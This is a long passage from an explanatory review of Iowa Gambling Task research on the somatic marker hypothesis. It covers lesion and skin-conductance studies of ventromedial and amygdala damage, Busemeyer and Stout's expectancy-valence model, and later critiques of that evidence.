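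The player learns of the win and the penalty on the same turn, so the "future" consequence is the next card with a penalty, rather than a delayed penalty from the current card. To choose well, the player has to combine the results of many cards into an estimate and let that estimate outweigh the amount that every card is sure to pay or cost. The patients could therefore have trouble imagining what will happen, but they could equally have trouble forming or keeping an average of what has happened already.

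In both the original and the reversed game, the decks that look best at the start turn out to be the worst, so a good player has to give up an early preference. People who have trouble doing this would fail at both games even if they cared about the future as much as anyone else. Researchers later tested this possibility by reordering the cards.

### Making the consequences worse

Bechara, Tranel and Damasio ran a second experiment to test whether the patients would learn if the stakes were higher. The decks changed as the player drew from them. In A′B′C′D′, the version based on the original game, the bad decks' penalties became more frequent in A′ and larger in B′. In the reversed version, E′F′G′H′, wins became rarer or smaller in the bad decks F′ and H′. The good decks improved in both versions.

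Neither change moved the patients away from the bad decks, so it is unlikely that the original penalties were just too small for them to notice. The result is less helpful in deciding whether the patients failed to consider the future or failed to learn from the past, because larger penalties would not help someone who cannot learn from them.

These versions ran on a computer, with 60 cards in each deck instead of 40 so that players were less likely to use one up. Kalidindi and colleagues found no study that compared real cards with a computer version using identical payoffs, but they note that healthy players' scores followed much the same course in both.

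Published descriptions of the changing decks differ slightly. Kalidindi and colleagues report that deck B′'s penalty grows by 10 percent after every ten cards and that penalties in the good decks shrink. In the clinical version that Lin and colleagues tabulate, which Bechara later published with a manual, deck B's penalty rises 20 percent after the first ten cards, from 1,250 to 1,500 dollars. The average win rises as well. The net loss from ten cards in a bad deck grows from 250 dollars at first to 1,000 dollars by the sixth set of ten, while the net gain from a good deck grows from 250 to 375 dollars. Deck D's penalty also grows, but more slowly than its wins. A choice model fitted with the wrong schedule would use wins and losses that differ from those the players experienced.

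### Memory or missing value

In 1994, Bechara and colleagues offered two possible reasons why the patients might ignore future outcomes. The patients might picture those outcomes but lose them from working memory before they could reason about them. Or they might keep the outcomes in mind without any sense of whether they were good or bad, as the somatic marker hypothesis predicts.

In *Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1998) gave the card game and two memory tests to 21 healthy people, nine patients with ventromedial damage and ten with damage higher up in the frontal lobes, on the outer or inner surface. In one memory test, four cards appeared on a screen for two seconds, two of them face up. The cards then vanished for up to a minute while the participant read meaningless sentences aloud to prevent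 rehearsal. When the cards came back face down, the participant had to pick the two that had been face up. The other test had the same delays, but the participant saw one red or black card and later had to choose the cards of the other colour.

Four of the ventromedial patients, whose damage lay towards the front, did badly at the card game but performed normally on the memory tests. The other five, whose damage reached further back, did badly at both. Patients with damage higher up on the right side did badly on the memory tests but played the card game normally. Those with damage higher up on the left performed normally on both.

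These opposite dissociations are good evidence that people can play badly without having poor working memory. The groups were very small, though, and the patients with right-sided damage chose good cards at a rate near the bottom of the normal range. Working memory may therefore help people play the game, even if losing it does not cause the ventromedial patients' failure.

The memory tests also measured a narrower ability than the game requires. Patients had to remember for a minute which two cards had been face up, while the game requires keeping a rough value for each of four decks over 100 choices as wins and penalties keep coming. The four patients with normal memory scores might still have forgotten old losses too quickly, which a modeller would represent with a high learning rate and no somatic marker.

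Poor working memory and a missing sense of good and bad are hard to separate as explanations for the patients' choices because, on Damasio's account, losing somatic markers could cause both. Either poor or normal memory in a ventromedial patient would therefore be compatible with his hypothesis. Behaviour in the card game could not show which explanation was right, and the Iowa group had already begun to record players' skin conductance in the seconds before each choice.

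## Skin conductance, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, 1996 to 2005

A somatic marker that works through the body loop should change skin conductance just before a choice, while the player is considering a deck. In 1996 Bechara, Tranel and the Damasios reported their first recordings from those few seconds. Over the next three years the Iowa group used the same method to test whether players react before they know which decks are bad, and whether damage to the amygdala harms decisions in the same way as damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

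### Sweat before the card

Twelve healthy people and seven patients with ventromedial damage on both sides played the original game while researchers recorded their skin conductance. For each card, the researchers measured the response in the five seconds or so before the player picked it and in the five seconds after. A response before the pick was anticipatory. A response after it was a reward response if the card only paid the player, and a punishment response if the card also brought a loss, such as the 1,250 dollars lost on the ninth card of deck B.

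Healthy players and patients both showed skin conductance responses after wins and penalties. In the first few draws, neither group responded before choosing a card. Healthy players began to do so after they had drawn several cards from each deck and had met both wins and penalties, and their anticipatory responses became larger before cards from decks A and B than before cards from C and D. The patients never developed anticipatory responses.

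The gambling task was a better test than the disturbing pictures because the patients had to make decisions. They sweated after wins and losses in the same session, so neither faulty nerves nor complete indifference to the money can explain why they did not sweat beforehand. The Iowa group concluded that the patients could no longer produce a bodily state in response to an outcome they only imagined.

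The missing responses and the bad choices occur together, but the experiment does not show that one causes the other. A player who does not expect a penalty has no reason to sweat, whatever process in the brain makes the choice. The healthy players' responses are also ambiguous, because decks A and B have larger wins and a wider spread of outcomes than C and D, and skin conductance does not reveal whether a player dreads a penalty or is excited about a win. Researchers have since pooled recordings from many laboratories to see how well the responses predict good play.

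By 2000 the Iowa group had recorded skin conductance in 55 healthy people and 15 ventromedial patients, and no patient with damage on both sides had played well. About one in five of the healthy people also played badly, choosing more bad cards than good ones, and these people described themselves as risk takers. Unlike the patients, they produced anticipatory responses. The researchers suggested that risk takers get the bodily warning but override it. That explanation fits the recordings poorly, because these players often responded slightly less before the bad decks than before the good ones.

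A taste for risk is also a poor explanation of the patients' choices. Robert Rogers and colleagues found in 1999 that, in a different game, people with orbitofrontal damage bet less of their winnings than healthy people did. They also took longer to decide but made worse choices.

### Asking players what they know

If the anticipatory response is a covert marker, it should appear before the player can say which decks are bad. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, tested this with ten healthy people and six ventromedial patients. They stopped the game to question the players after card 20 and after every tenth card that followed. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, report that the researchers asked the players each time to tell them everything they knew about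 the game and how they felt about it.

The researchers used the answers to divide each healthy player's game into four periods. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) gives the average card at which each period began.

| Period | Average start | What the player could say | Anticipatory responses in healthy players | Choices of healthy players |
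|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-punishment | Card 1 | Nothing useful, having met no penalty | None to speak of | More from A and B |
| Pre-hunch | Around card 10 | No idea what was going on | Rose sharply | A slight shift away from A and B |
| Hunch | Around card 50 | Liked or disliked certain decks and guessed which were risky | Continued | More from C and D |
| Conceptual | Around card 80 | Which decks were good or bad, and why | Continued | More from C and D |

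Players varied widely around the averages, entering the hunch period between cards 30 and 80 and the conceptual period between cards 60 and 90.

In the pre-hunch period, the healthy players had begun to react physically to the decks and to change their choices, though they said they knew nothing. The researchers concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does" and thought that without these biases, conscious knowledge might not be enough for good choices.

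The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. The shift towards the good decks in the pre-hunch period was small and not statistically significant, as Maia and McClelland point out in a paper that also argues the players knew more than the study claimed. The timing is also imprecise. The pre-hunch period lasted about 40 cards on average and the researchers asked their questions ten cards apart, so a player who formed a hunch at card 41 would have been recorded as having no hunch until card 50. Three of the ten healthy players never reached the conceptual period and still chose well. But all three had reached the hunch period, so they show that people can play well without a full explanation, which is much less surprising than playing well with no knowledge.

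None of the six patients ever reported a hunch or developed anticipatory responses. Three of them still reached the conceptual period and could say which decks were bad and why, but they kept taking more cards from those decks than from the good ones. E.V.R. had shown the same gap between what he knew and what he did in his daily life, and the experiment reproduced it in a game where the researchers could count every choice. The results also suggest that knowing a deck is bad is not enough to make a person sweat before choosing it.

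Damasio's account could explain the missing hunches. The researchers counted a player who merely disliked a deck as having a hunch, and a dislike without a reason is close to what Damasio calls an overt marker, or gut feeling. Someone without markers would have no such feelings but could still work out which decks were bad from the wins and penalties. Only three patients did so, so this explanation is tentative.

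Bechara and colleagues later based the hypothesis mainly on this second result. They distinguish knowing the facts of a situation from being aware of a marker, and they say the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, however much the person knows. On this reading, the hypothesis could still hold even if every healthy player understood the decks from the start. It then depends less on the 1997 timing, but it no longer makes its most surprising prediction, that the body can guide a person who has no idea what to do.

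### Damage to the amygdala

Damasio held that the amygdala helps produce emotional reactions, so his account implied that people who had lost it would also decide badly. In *Different contributions of the human amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex to decision-making*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1999) compared healthy people with two small groups of patients. One group had damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain and an intact ventromedial cortex, and the other had the reverse. All of them played the card game while the researchers recorded their skin conductance.

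Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage and patients with amygdala damage both chose badly, and neither group developed anticipatory skin conductance responses while considering risky cards. The ventromedial patients still responded after winning or losing play money, but the amygdala patients did not, and could lose 1,250 dollars on a card with no measurable response.

In this study the ventromedial patients also responded less strongly than healthy players after large losses, although the Iowa group found no significant difference in the later experiment with the reversed decks. The groups were small enough that both results could come from the same modest weakness in the patients' responses.

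The researchers also used a conditioning test to see whether the patients could learn a simple fear. Participants watched slides of four plain colours, at first without any noise, until their initial reactions had faded. Then a startling 100-decibel noise, about as loud as a power tool, followed one of the colours but not the others. A person who has learned the connection sweats when that colour appears. Finally, the researchers stopped the noise and watched this reaction fade.

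The ventromedial patients learned to sweat at the colour, as ten patients with this kind of damage had in earlier work, but the amygdala patients did not. A general inability to attach a bodily reaction to a neutral object therefore cannot explain why the ventromedial patients failed to sweat before the bad decks.

Emotion normally makes events easier to remember, and other researchers had found that this effect depends on the amygdala. The Iowa group tested the effect in healthy people and a few ventromedial patients by showing them 16 pictures, half of them neutral, such as farm scenes, and half gruesome. Participants saw some pictures once and others up to eight times, and five minutes later they had to recall what the pictures showed. Like the healthy people, the ventromedial patients remembered the gruesome pictures better than the neutral ones, so the gruesome pictures had, in some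 sense, upset them enough to improve their memory.

| Function | Amygdala damage | Ventromedial prefrontal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from the good decks | Lost | Lost |
| Anticipatory response before risky cards | Lost | Lost |
| Bodily response after a win or a penalty | Lost | Kept, sometimes weaker than normal |
| Learned response to a colour paired with a loud noise | Lost | Kept |
| Better memory for emotional events | Lost, in other researchers' studies | Kept |

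The amygdala patients failed every test in the table, while the ventromedial patients failed only some. The table would look much the same if amygdala damage simply weakened every bodily reaction more than ventromedial damage did. A test that the amygdala patients passed and the ventromedial patients failed would make the evidence that the two regions do different jobs more convincing.

### Things present and things remembered

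The Iowa group turned these results into a theory about what sets off a bodily state. In *Role of the Amygdala in Decision-Making*, Bechara, Damasio and Damasio (2003) start from the idea that the amygdala and the ventromedial cortex both connect information about the outside world with information about the state of the body, but at different levels. A primary inducer produces a pleasant or unpleasant bodily state directly, whether innately or through learning. Examples are a snake on the path and the news that one has just lost a lot of money. A secondary inducer is a thought that produces such a state, such as the memory of meeting the snake or the idea of losing the money. In their theory, the amygdala is essential for bodily states set off by primary inducers, and the ventromedial cortex for those set off by secondary inducers.

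In the card game, the process would begin when a player draws a card with a large penalty from deck B. The penalty is a primary inducer, and the amygdala triggers a bodily response to it. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between the deck and that response. When the player next considers deck B, she thinks of what she might lose, and the ventromedial cortex uses the link to bring back part of the response before she chooses.

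Amygdala damage stops this process at the beginning, because the penalty causes no bodily response. The ventromedial cortex then has nothing to link to the deck, and no anticipatory response can follow. With ventromedial damage, the penalty still makes the player sweat, but that response is not linked to the deck and so has no effect on later choices. Patients with either kind of damage therefore choose without a marker, which matches the first two rows of the table.

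The theory also predicts that ventromedial patients should have trouble reacting to memories. The Iowa group asked eight of them to recall times they had felt happy, sad, afraid and angry, then to relive each one while the researchers recorded skin conductance, heart rate and other signs. For comparison, the patients imagined an ordinary morning of showering, dressing and going to work. All eight could describe emotional events. They reacted more to the angry memories than to the ordinary morning, so they could still partly produce a bodily state from a thought. They relived fear less reliably, and some could not relive it at all. Most had difficulty reliving happiness or sadness.

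These results support the view that ventromedial damage weakens the response to memories, whereas the card game suggests that the response is lost. The researchers called the results preliminary. A weakened response could still matter in the game, since the thought of losing play money is a much milder prompt than the memory of a furious argument. But the theory's proponents would then need to specify how strong a thought must be before a damaged ventromedial cortex can respond to it.

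The earlier experiment with disturbing pictures is harder to reconcile with the theory. A photograph of a mutilated body is in front of the viewer, so it looks like a primary inducer, and patients with an intact amygdala should react to it. The ventromedial patients did not react until they had to describe the pictures aloud. The photograph could reasonably be considered partly a secondary inducer, since it is harmless and may upset people only when they think about what it shows. But describing a picture aloud surely makes a person think about it more, and the patients then reacted normally.

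The decks raise a similar problem. In the theory, an object can become a primary inducer through learning, as the coloured slide did when the noise followed it. Deck B is also a visible object that an unpleasant event sometimes follows, so if ventromedial patients can learn to sweat at a colour, they should be able to do the same with a deck. One difference is that every card from deck B also pays 100 dollars and only one in ten brings the penalty, so judging the deck requires combining many mixed outcomes. The ventromedial cortex may be necessary only for associations of that kind. If so, the important difference between the two tests would be how complicated the outcomes are, and the distinction between present and remembered things would explain less than the theory claims.

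In a later lesion study, *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Decision Making for Risky Gains and Losses*, patients with amygdala damage made poor decisions about possible gains but normal ones about possible losses, while patients with ventromedial damage did badly with both. The study measured decisions under risk, in which people can consider the odds without learning them from a long run of cards. Amygdala patients may therefore avoid a loss they can foresee, even though they do not learn to avoid a deck that has previously produced losses. The result also weakens the idea that every sensible choice about losses requires the amygdala to trigger a bodily state.

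### Damage early and late in life

Damasio thinks people form most of their somatic markers while growing up, so the age at which someone suffers brain damage should affect what they lose.

An adult who loses the ventromedial cortex has already learned how people ought to behave. E.V.R. could still say what a decent person would do in Saver's social problems, but that knowledge no longer guided him. A baby with the same damage has not learned this yet, and if children learn social rules partly because breaking them feels bad, the child should grow up without a proper grasp of the rules.

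In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues examined two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before the age of 16 months. Their basic mental abilities were normal, but like patients injured as adults, they behaved very badly towards others and ignored the future consequences of their decisions. Their bodily responses to the prospect of punishment were also abnormal, and attempts to correct their behaviour did not work. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems.

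Damasio's account predicts this difference, but two cases cannot establish it. Both people had also lived with the consequences of their injury throughout childhood. Years of conflict with parents and teachers could have affected their moral reasoning, even if the missing links had no direct effect on it.

The theory of primary and secondary inducers implies that amygdala damage would have different effects in adulthood and in infancy. A person who loses the amygdala as an adult should keep the links that the ventromedial cortex formed earlier, so remembering a frightening event from before the injury could still bring on a bodily state, even though a new frightening event would not. Someone who lost it in infancy would never have had the original responses for the ventromedial cortex to store, so neither new events nor memories should produce a normal reaction.

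Emotional memories would therefore provide the missing test in the opposite direction. People with late amygdala damage should react when they recall old emotional events, while ventromedial patients should react weakly. The card game cannot provide this test because the decks are new to everyone, so players must form new links to succeed. Under the theory, amygdala damage at any age should prevent this.

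Experiments on monkeys support this last point. Researchers used a toxin to destroy the amygdala in five rhesus monkeys one or two weeks after birth, then tested them at four and six years of age alongside four monkeys that had undergone a sham operation. The injured monkeys learned which objects came with a food reward as well as the others did. But when the researchers reduced the value of one of the foods, the injured monkeys had great difficulty switching away from the objects paired with it. Monkeys that had lost the amygdala as adults behaved similarly, so the young brain had not compensated for the loss. Because the monkeys learned these associations after the injury, the result does not test whether associations learned before it survive.

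### The pattern a model has to reproduce

A small set of equations shows what a model of both lesions needs. Let *a* stand for the strength of the amygdala's response to an outcome and *v* for the ability of the ventromedial cortex to bring that response back:

bodily response = *a* × outcome

new link = old link + learning rate × (bodily response − old link)

anticipatory state = *v* × link

In a healthy player, *a* and *v* are both 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the link for deck B rises to 57 over its first eight cards and falls to −64 after the penalty on the ninth, exactly as the estimated value did earlier, but these numbers now represent a state of the body. The next time the player considers deck B, an anticipatory state of −64 discourages her from choosing it.

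To simulate amygdala damage, a modeler sets *a* to 0. The penalty then produces no bodily response, and every link stays at 0. To simulate ventromedial damage, the modeler leaves *a* at 1 and sets *v* to 0. The penalty then produces a full response of −1,150, but the anticipatory state for every deck is 0. The model therefore reproduces the first three rows of the table. If the anticipatory state alone guides the choice, the softmax rule picks each deck 25 percent of the time in both simulated patients, because all four decks have the same value.

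Ventromedial patients learned to sweat at the colour that came before the noise, so the model needs a second route by which a simple signal can reach the amygdala when *v* is 0. The modeller must then explain why a coloured slide can use that route and a deck of cards cannot. Healthy players showed no clear anticipatory response before their first penalty, but the equations give a link of 57 after eight straight wins from deck B, nearly as large as the −64 after the penalty. Skin conductance measures the size of a response but not its sign, so the two should look almost the same on the recording. To match the data, the model may have to give penalties a larger effect on the body than wins.

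Random play also does not match the ventromedial patients' pooled scores, which rose until the middle of the game and then fell back below zero. Something other than the marker must have drawn the patients to the decks that paid 100 dollars a card.

Three of the six patients with ventromedial damage in the 1997 study could explain which decks were bad but continued to choose them. A model with a single value for each deck cannot reproduce this behavior, because a value that let the patient identify deck B as bad would also steer the patient away from it. The model needs knowledge that the player can report and a separate signal that controls choice, so that ventromedial damage can cut off the signal and leave the knowledge intact.

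## The first choice model fitted to the task, 2002 to 2005

A net score reduces 100 choices to one number, so very different players can get the same score. Someone who takes 50 cards from the bad decks before learning to take the other 50 from the good decks scores 0, and so does someone who takes a card from each deck in turn for the whole game and learns nothing. By the early 2000s researchers had found poor play in people with Huntington's disease, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and people with long histories of drug use, and they usually concluded that these groups shared one defect in decision-making.

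The Iowa group had tried to separate the possible causes by redesigning the decks. Jerome Busemeyer and Julie Stout, psychologists at Indiana University, instead looked at the order in which people chose cards. In *A contribution of cognitive decision models to clinical assessment* (2002), they compared three models of how a player might choose, using the card-by-card records of 14 people with Huntington's disease, 20 with Parkinson's disease and 33 healthy people.

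In the strategy-switching model, a player at first favours the decks with large wins and may switch to the others after heavy losses. In the Bayesian expected-utility model, the player estimates how likely each outcome is in each deck, revises the estimates after every card and favours the deck with the best prospects. In the expectancy-valence model, the player keeps one running value for each deck, which rises with wins and falls with losses, and doesn't estimate probabilities. This model fitted the choices best, and Busemeyer and Stout used it to separate the motivational, learning and response components of the Huntington's patients' poor play.

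### The equations

The first equation turns money into a felt value, which Busemeyer and Stout called a valence:

felt value = (1 − w) × win − w × size of loss

The weight on losses, w, lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5 a dollar lost counts as much as a dollar won, and at 0 the player ignores losses.

The second is the prediction-error rule described earlier, applied to felt values instead of dollars:

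new expectancy = old expectancy + a × (felt value − old expectancy)

Here a is the learning rate, whereas in the equations for simulated lesions it stood for the amygdala. Only the chosen deck's expectancy changes.

The third is the softmax rule, with a consistency that changes during the game:

chance of choosing a deck = exp(θ × its expectancy) ÷ the sum of exp(θ × expectancy) over all four decks

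θ = (card number ÷ 10) raised to the power c

Here c sets how fast the multiplier θ grows or shrinks, whereas in the simpler softmax rule c was itself the multiplier. Suppose a player weighs wins and losses equally and has learned the long-run felt values exactly, +12.50 for each good deck and −12.50 for each bad one. With money counted in hundreds of dollars, she picks a good deck 56 percent of the time on the tenth card, whatever c is. By the hundredth card, she does so 92 percent of the time if c is 1 and 51 percent of the time if c is −1. A negative c therefore describes someone whose choices become more random during the game, perhaps because of boredom or tiredness.

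The effect of w is easiest to see in a deck like B. Suppose each of ten cards pays 100 dollars and the tenth also costs 1,250, with a learning rate of 0.2 and an expectancy that starts at 0.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Felt value of each of the first nine cards | +50 | +80 |
| Expectancy after nine cards | +43 | +69 |
| Felt value of the tenth card | −575 | −170 |
| Expectancy after ten cards | −80 | +21 |

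Both players have seen the same ten cards and lost 250 dollars, but the first now has good reason to leave the deck, while the second still finds it attractive.

The average card from a bad deck wins 100 dollars and loses 125, while the average card from a good deck wins 50 and loses 25. The bad decks therefore have the higher felt value when w is below one third. When w is above two thirds, even the good decks have a negative felt value.

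A high learning rate can also lead a player back to deck B. With w at 0.5 and a at 0.8, the tenth card lowers the expectancy to −450, but two more winning cards raise it to +30. With a at 0.2, it would take five winning cards to raise the expectancy above zero.

To fit the model to a player, the researcher gives it the cards the player turned over. The model calculates a probability for each next choice, and a computer searches for the values of w, a and c that make the whole sequence most probable. The researcher then compares the result with a baseline that also has three parameters, the shares of cards the player took from decks A, B and C, which determine the share from D. These shares come from the player's whole game, but the baseline gives each deck the same probability on card 1 as on card 100. If the learning model does better, the player's choices probably depended on earlier outcomes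 in roughly the way the equations describe.

### Ten groups on one map

In *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations between Neuropsychological Disorders* (2004, published in *Psychological Science* in 2005), Yechiam, Busemeyer and colleagues collected the results of fitting the model to ten groups. They subtracted a control group's average parameters from those of each group. They then plotted each group as a circle, with the weight on gains (1 − w) on one axis, the learning rate on the other, and the circle's size showing the group's consistency.

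The table lists the statistically significant differences from controls. The last column gives the share of players whose choices the model predicted better than the baseline did.

| Group | People | Difference from controls | Model beat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 21 | Higher learning rate, less consistent | 76% |
| Right somatosensory and insular damage | 22 | Less consistent | 62% |
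| Asperger's syndrome | 15 | More weight on losses, less consistent | 66% |
| Parkinson's disease | 20 | None | 75% |
| Huntington's disease | 14 | None | 75% |
| Long-term cocaine users | 12 | More weight on gains | 69% |
| Long-term cannabis users | 25 | More weight on gains, higher learning rate | 24% |
| Young users of several drugs | 39 | None | 49% |
| Young people with alcohol problems | 27 | None | 67% |
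| Healthy people aged 65 to 88 | 63 | More weight on gains, more consistent | 61% |

Cocaine users and ventromedial patients both choose badly, but on this analysis the cocaine users are drawn to wins, while the patients lose track of older outcomes and apply what they have learned inconsistently. The distinction is useful if it holds. The cannabis result is the least trustworthy, because for three in four players, fixed percentages for choosing each deck predicted the choices at least as well as the model.

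Subtracting the controls' weights matters because a weight is hard to interpret alone. In *Neurocognitive deficits related to poor decision-making in people behind bars*, Yechiam, Kanz and colleagues give median weights that correspond to a w of 0.40 for healthy volunteers with an average age of 29, and 0.26 for a healthy group with an average age of 53. With the original decks, a w of 0.26 would make the bad decks feel better than the good ones. In the computer version, the bad decks get worse as the game goes on, so by the sixth set of ten cards they feel better than the good ones only if w is below about 0.26.

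### Where the ventromedial patients fell

The 21 ventromedial patients weighed wins against losses much as their controls did. This agrees with the Iowa group's conclusion from the reversed decks that the patients neither craved reward nor ignored punishment. The evidence is weaker than that from the reversed decks in one respect, because w is a single balance between wins and losses. A player unusually excited by wins and one unusually indifferent to losses would both have a low w.

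The patients' two abnormal parameters also explain their early return to a deck after a large loss, which the simple learning rule could not explain. An inconsistent player will soon draw from the deck again by chance, and if the learning rate is high, one or two wins of 100 dollars are enough to cancel the loss's effect.

On this reading, the patients are shortsighted about the past, and they keep choosing deck B because recent wins outweigh the earlier loss of 1,250 dollars. Yechiam and colleagues point out that this fits an experiment by Leland and Grafman, in which ventromedial patients decided as well as other people when the task required no learning. But the lesion study *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Decision Making for Risky Gains and Losses* found that such patients decided badly even when they could consider the odds, so fading memories of old outcomes probably don't explain the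 whole defect.

Hochman, Yechiam and Bechara (2010), in *Recency gets larger as lesions move from anterior to posterior locations*, fitted the model to the first game that each of 14 Iowa patients had ever played and measured how much of each part of the prefrontal cortex the patient had lost. Patients with more damage towards the back of the ventromedial region had higher learning rates, with a correlation of 0.77 on the right side and 0.59 on the left. Damage towards the front correlated more weakly with the learning rate, at 0.47 and 0.41, and neither correlation was significant. The extent of the damage was not related to the weight on gains or to consistency.

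They explain this by the region's anatomy. The back of the region connects directly with the structures that trigger and register bodily states, while the front connects with them only through other areas, so damage at the back would cut off the front as well. They also conclude that therapists should spend less effort warning such patients about future consequences and more helping them use experiences from further in the past.

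The study had no control group, though, and it tested 24 correlations, between eight areas and three parameters, in only 14 people, so one of them would probably look significant by chance. The strongest, at 0.77, is hard to dismiss as chance. A more serious worry is that it depends on fitting the model to each patient separately. In *Bayesian parameter estimation in the Expectancy Valence model* (2010), researchers at the University of Amsterdam showed that the parameters are difficult to estimate for a single player. They proposed estimating all the players' parameters together, so that the group's data make each person's estimates more stable.

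Humphries, Bruno and colleagues (2015) fitted the model to the choices of drug users and of people who had played the task several times. They found that a person's estimates can cluster around two separate values, so the same 100 choices can have two explanations. In the worked example, a low weight on losses and a high learning rate can each keep a player at deck B, which suggests how this could happen. Group averages are less affected, so the ventromedial patients' place on the map is more trustworthy than any single patient's numbers.

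In their prison study, Yechiam, Kanz and colleagues placed 21 ventromedial patients on a second map. The patients again showed low consistency and a strong influence of recent outcomes, but this is little independent confirmation because their data also came from the Iowa group. The researchers also fitted the model to 81 prisoners. Drug and sex offenders gave more weight to gains, much as cocaine users did, and the ten people convicted of assault or murder were closest to the ventromedial patients on the map. But the violent offenders differed significantly from the controls only when the researchers added six robbers, a grouping they had not planned.

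The equations also have a flaw that better fitting methods cannot fix. Because losses count in proportion to their size, decks A and B have exactly the same felt value in the long run, as do C and D. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task*, searched the model's whole range of parameter values and found that it cannot produce a preference for decks with rare losses, which many healthy people have. Busemeyer and Stout were among the researchers who later looked for a replacement, as Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015) describe in *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks*.

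### What is emotional about the model

The words "valence" and "motivational" make the model sound like a theory of emotion, and its developers placed their results within Damasio's theory. Both of the loops Damasio proposed depend on the right somatosensory cortex and the neighbouring insula, which also registers the state of the body, which is why the 22 people with damage to these areas are the most important group on the map for his hypothesis.

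The patients did play badly. Bechara, Tranel and Hindes had reported in 1999 that these patients still had bodily reactions to wins and losses, but gave much weaker ratings of how good or bad they felt. In the fitted model, low consistency accounted for their poor play. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that the patients never learn to win because they never care about winning, and so stay with a deck after a win and leave it after a loss. The manuscript's abstract attributes such play to difficulty in creating "emotive patterns". The published abstract of *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations Between Neuropsychological Disorders* rightly puts "perhaps" before a similar phrase.

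The model has no separate parameter for how strongly a person feels wins and losses overall. If a patient feels every win and loss half as strongly as other people do, all four expectancies are half as large, which affects the patient's choices exactly as halving θ would. If the patient's true c is 1, the choices around card 100 will look like those of someone with normal feelings and a c of 0.7. Dulled emotion, boredom and carelessness can therefore all lead to the same low consistency.

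A missing somatic marker could affect the other parameters too. If losses leave a weaker bodily trace than wins, the fitted w will be low. If the trace fades too quickly, the learning rate will be high. Almost any combination of parameter values could therefore be consistent with the somatic marker hypothesis, but attention and memory could explain the same values. A fitted parameter is evidence about how a player values wins and losses, but it doesn't show whether a bodily state was involved.

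The expectancy equation has the same form as the earlier equation linking a deck to a bodily response. In the lesion model, however, a modeller can cut the signal that carries the link's effect to the choice. The expectancy-valence model has no such signal. Lowering c comes closest to the effect of cutting one, because the patient then has the right values but fails to follow them. But even when θ falls to zero, the player chooses evenly among the decks, whereas the three patients who could explain the decks in 1997 still preferred the bad ones. Other researchers began to build networks with separate parts for emotion in 2004.

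## The dispute over conscious knowledge, risk and reversal, 2002 to 2006

Busemeyer and Stout's model could describe how people played but not show whether a bodily signal guided their choices. The Iowa group's evidence for such a signal came mainly from skin conductance. Healthy players sweated before taking cards from the bad decks, apparently before they knew which decks were bad, and patients with ventromedial damage did not. From 2002 other laboratories looked for simpler explanations. Some proposed that the sweating was a response to risk, that players knew more than they told the Iowa researchers, or that the patients had trouble giving up an early preference. Others gave the game to people whose brains receive fewer signals from the body.

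### Sweating and the spread of the decks

Decks A and B lose money in the long run, and their results vary more than those of C and D. A player who sweats before taking a card from deck B may therefore be reacting to the deck's long-run losses, as Damasio's account requires, or only to its variability.

In 2002, Tomb, Hauser and colleagues tried to separate a deck's risk from its long-term payoff by building a version of the game that gave the larger wins and penalties to the good decks. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) describe the results in their review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*. Healthy volunteers chose mostly from the good decks in both versions. They sweated more before choosing from the decks with the larger wins and penalties, which were the bad decks in the original game and the good decks in the new one.

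The Iowa group replied that a marker can be positive, so the sweating in the new game might have reflected attraction to the good decks. They also suggested that it might have been an unconscious warning of a large penalty, which the players overrode because they knew the decks paid well. Either explanation could be true, but both weaken the original evidence. If a larger response can mean either attraction or warning, the brain needs another signal to tell them apart, and Maia and McClelland point out that the Iowa group had not recorded one. If the players overrode a warning, they played well by ignoring a marker.

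The reversed decks, in which every card costs money and some also bring a win, give a better answer, because the good decks, E and G, have the wider spread of outcomes. Kalidindi and colleagues summarise the Iowa group's recordings from the computer version. Healthy players' skin responses before the good decks grew by half during the second ten cards, then fell to about half their starting size. Their responses before the bad decks climbed slowly and nearly doubled. From about card 20 the players sweated more before the bad decks, although those decks were more predictable.

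| Game | Decks with the wider spread | Decks with the larger response beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Original decks | Bad | Bad |
| Version by Tomb and colleagues | Good | Good |
| Reversed decks | Good | Bad |

Spread alone cannot explain the last row, nor can value alone explain the middle one. Kalidindi and colleagues conclude that the responses reflect how good a deck is and perhaps also how risky it is. The size of the changes fits this conclusion. In the computer version of the original game, where value and spread push the response in the same direction, responses before the bad decks tripled after the first ten cards. The rise was smaller and slower with the reversed decks, where value and spread push in opposite directions. The results with the reversed decks also count against the idea of strong positive markers, because responses before E and G shrank as players came to prefer those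 decks.

The recordings have other weaknesses. Healthy players take few cards from the bad decks, most of them early in the game, so their average response before a bad deck depends on those few cards. Dunn and colleagues suggest that this could inflate the difference between responses before bad and good decks. In a study of 96 students by Crone and colleagues, only the best third of players sweated more before the bad decks. The middle third learned to choose well without any such difference. Suzuki and colleagues recorded larger responses before the risky decks in 40 Japanese students, but these did not grow during the game and were unrelated to how often a student chose those decks.

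Researchers also cannot easily tell whether the skin response comes before the decision. Amiez and colleagues found that monkeys playing a simpler game had skin responses after they had decided, while they waited for the reward. Human players may likewise settle on a deck a few seconds before they touch it. Because the skin takes one to three seconds to react, a response in the five seconds before a pick could reflect a choice already made.

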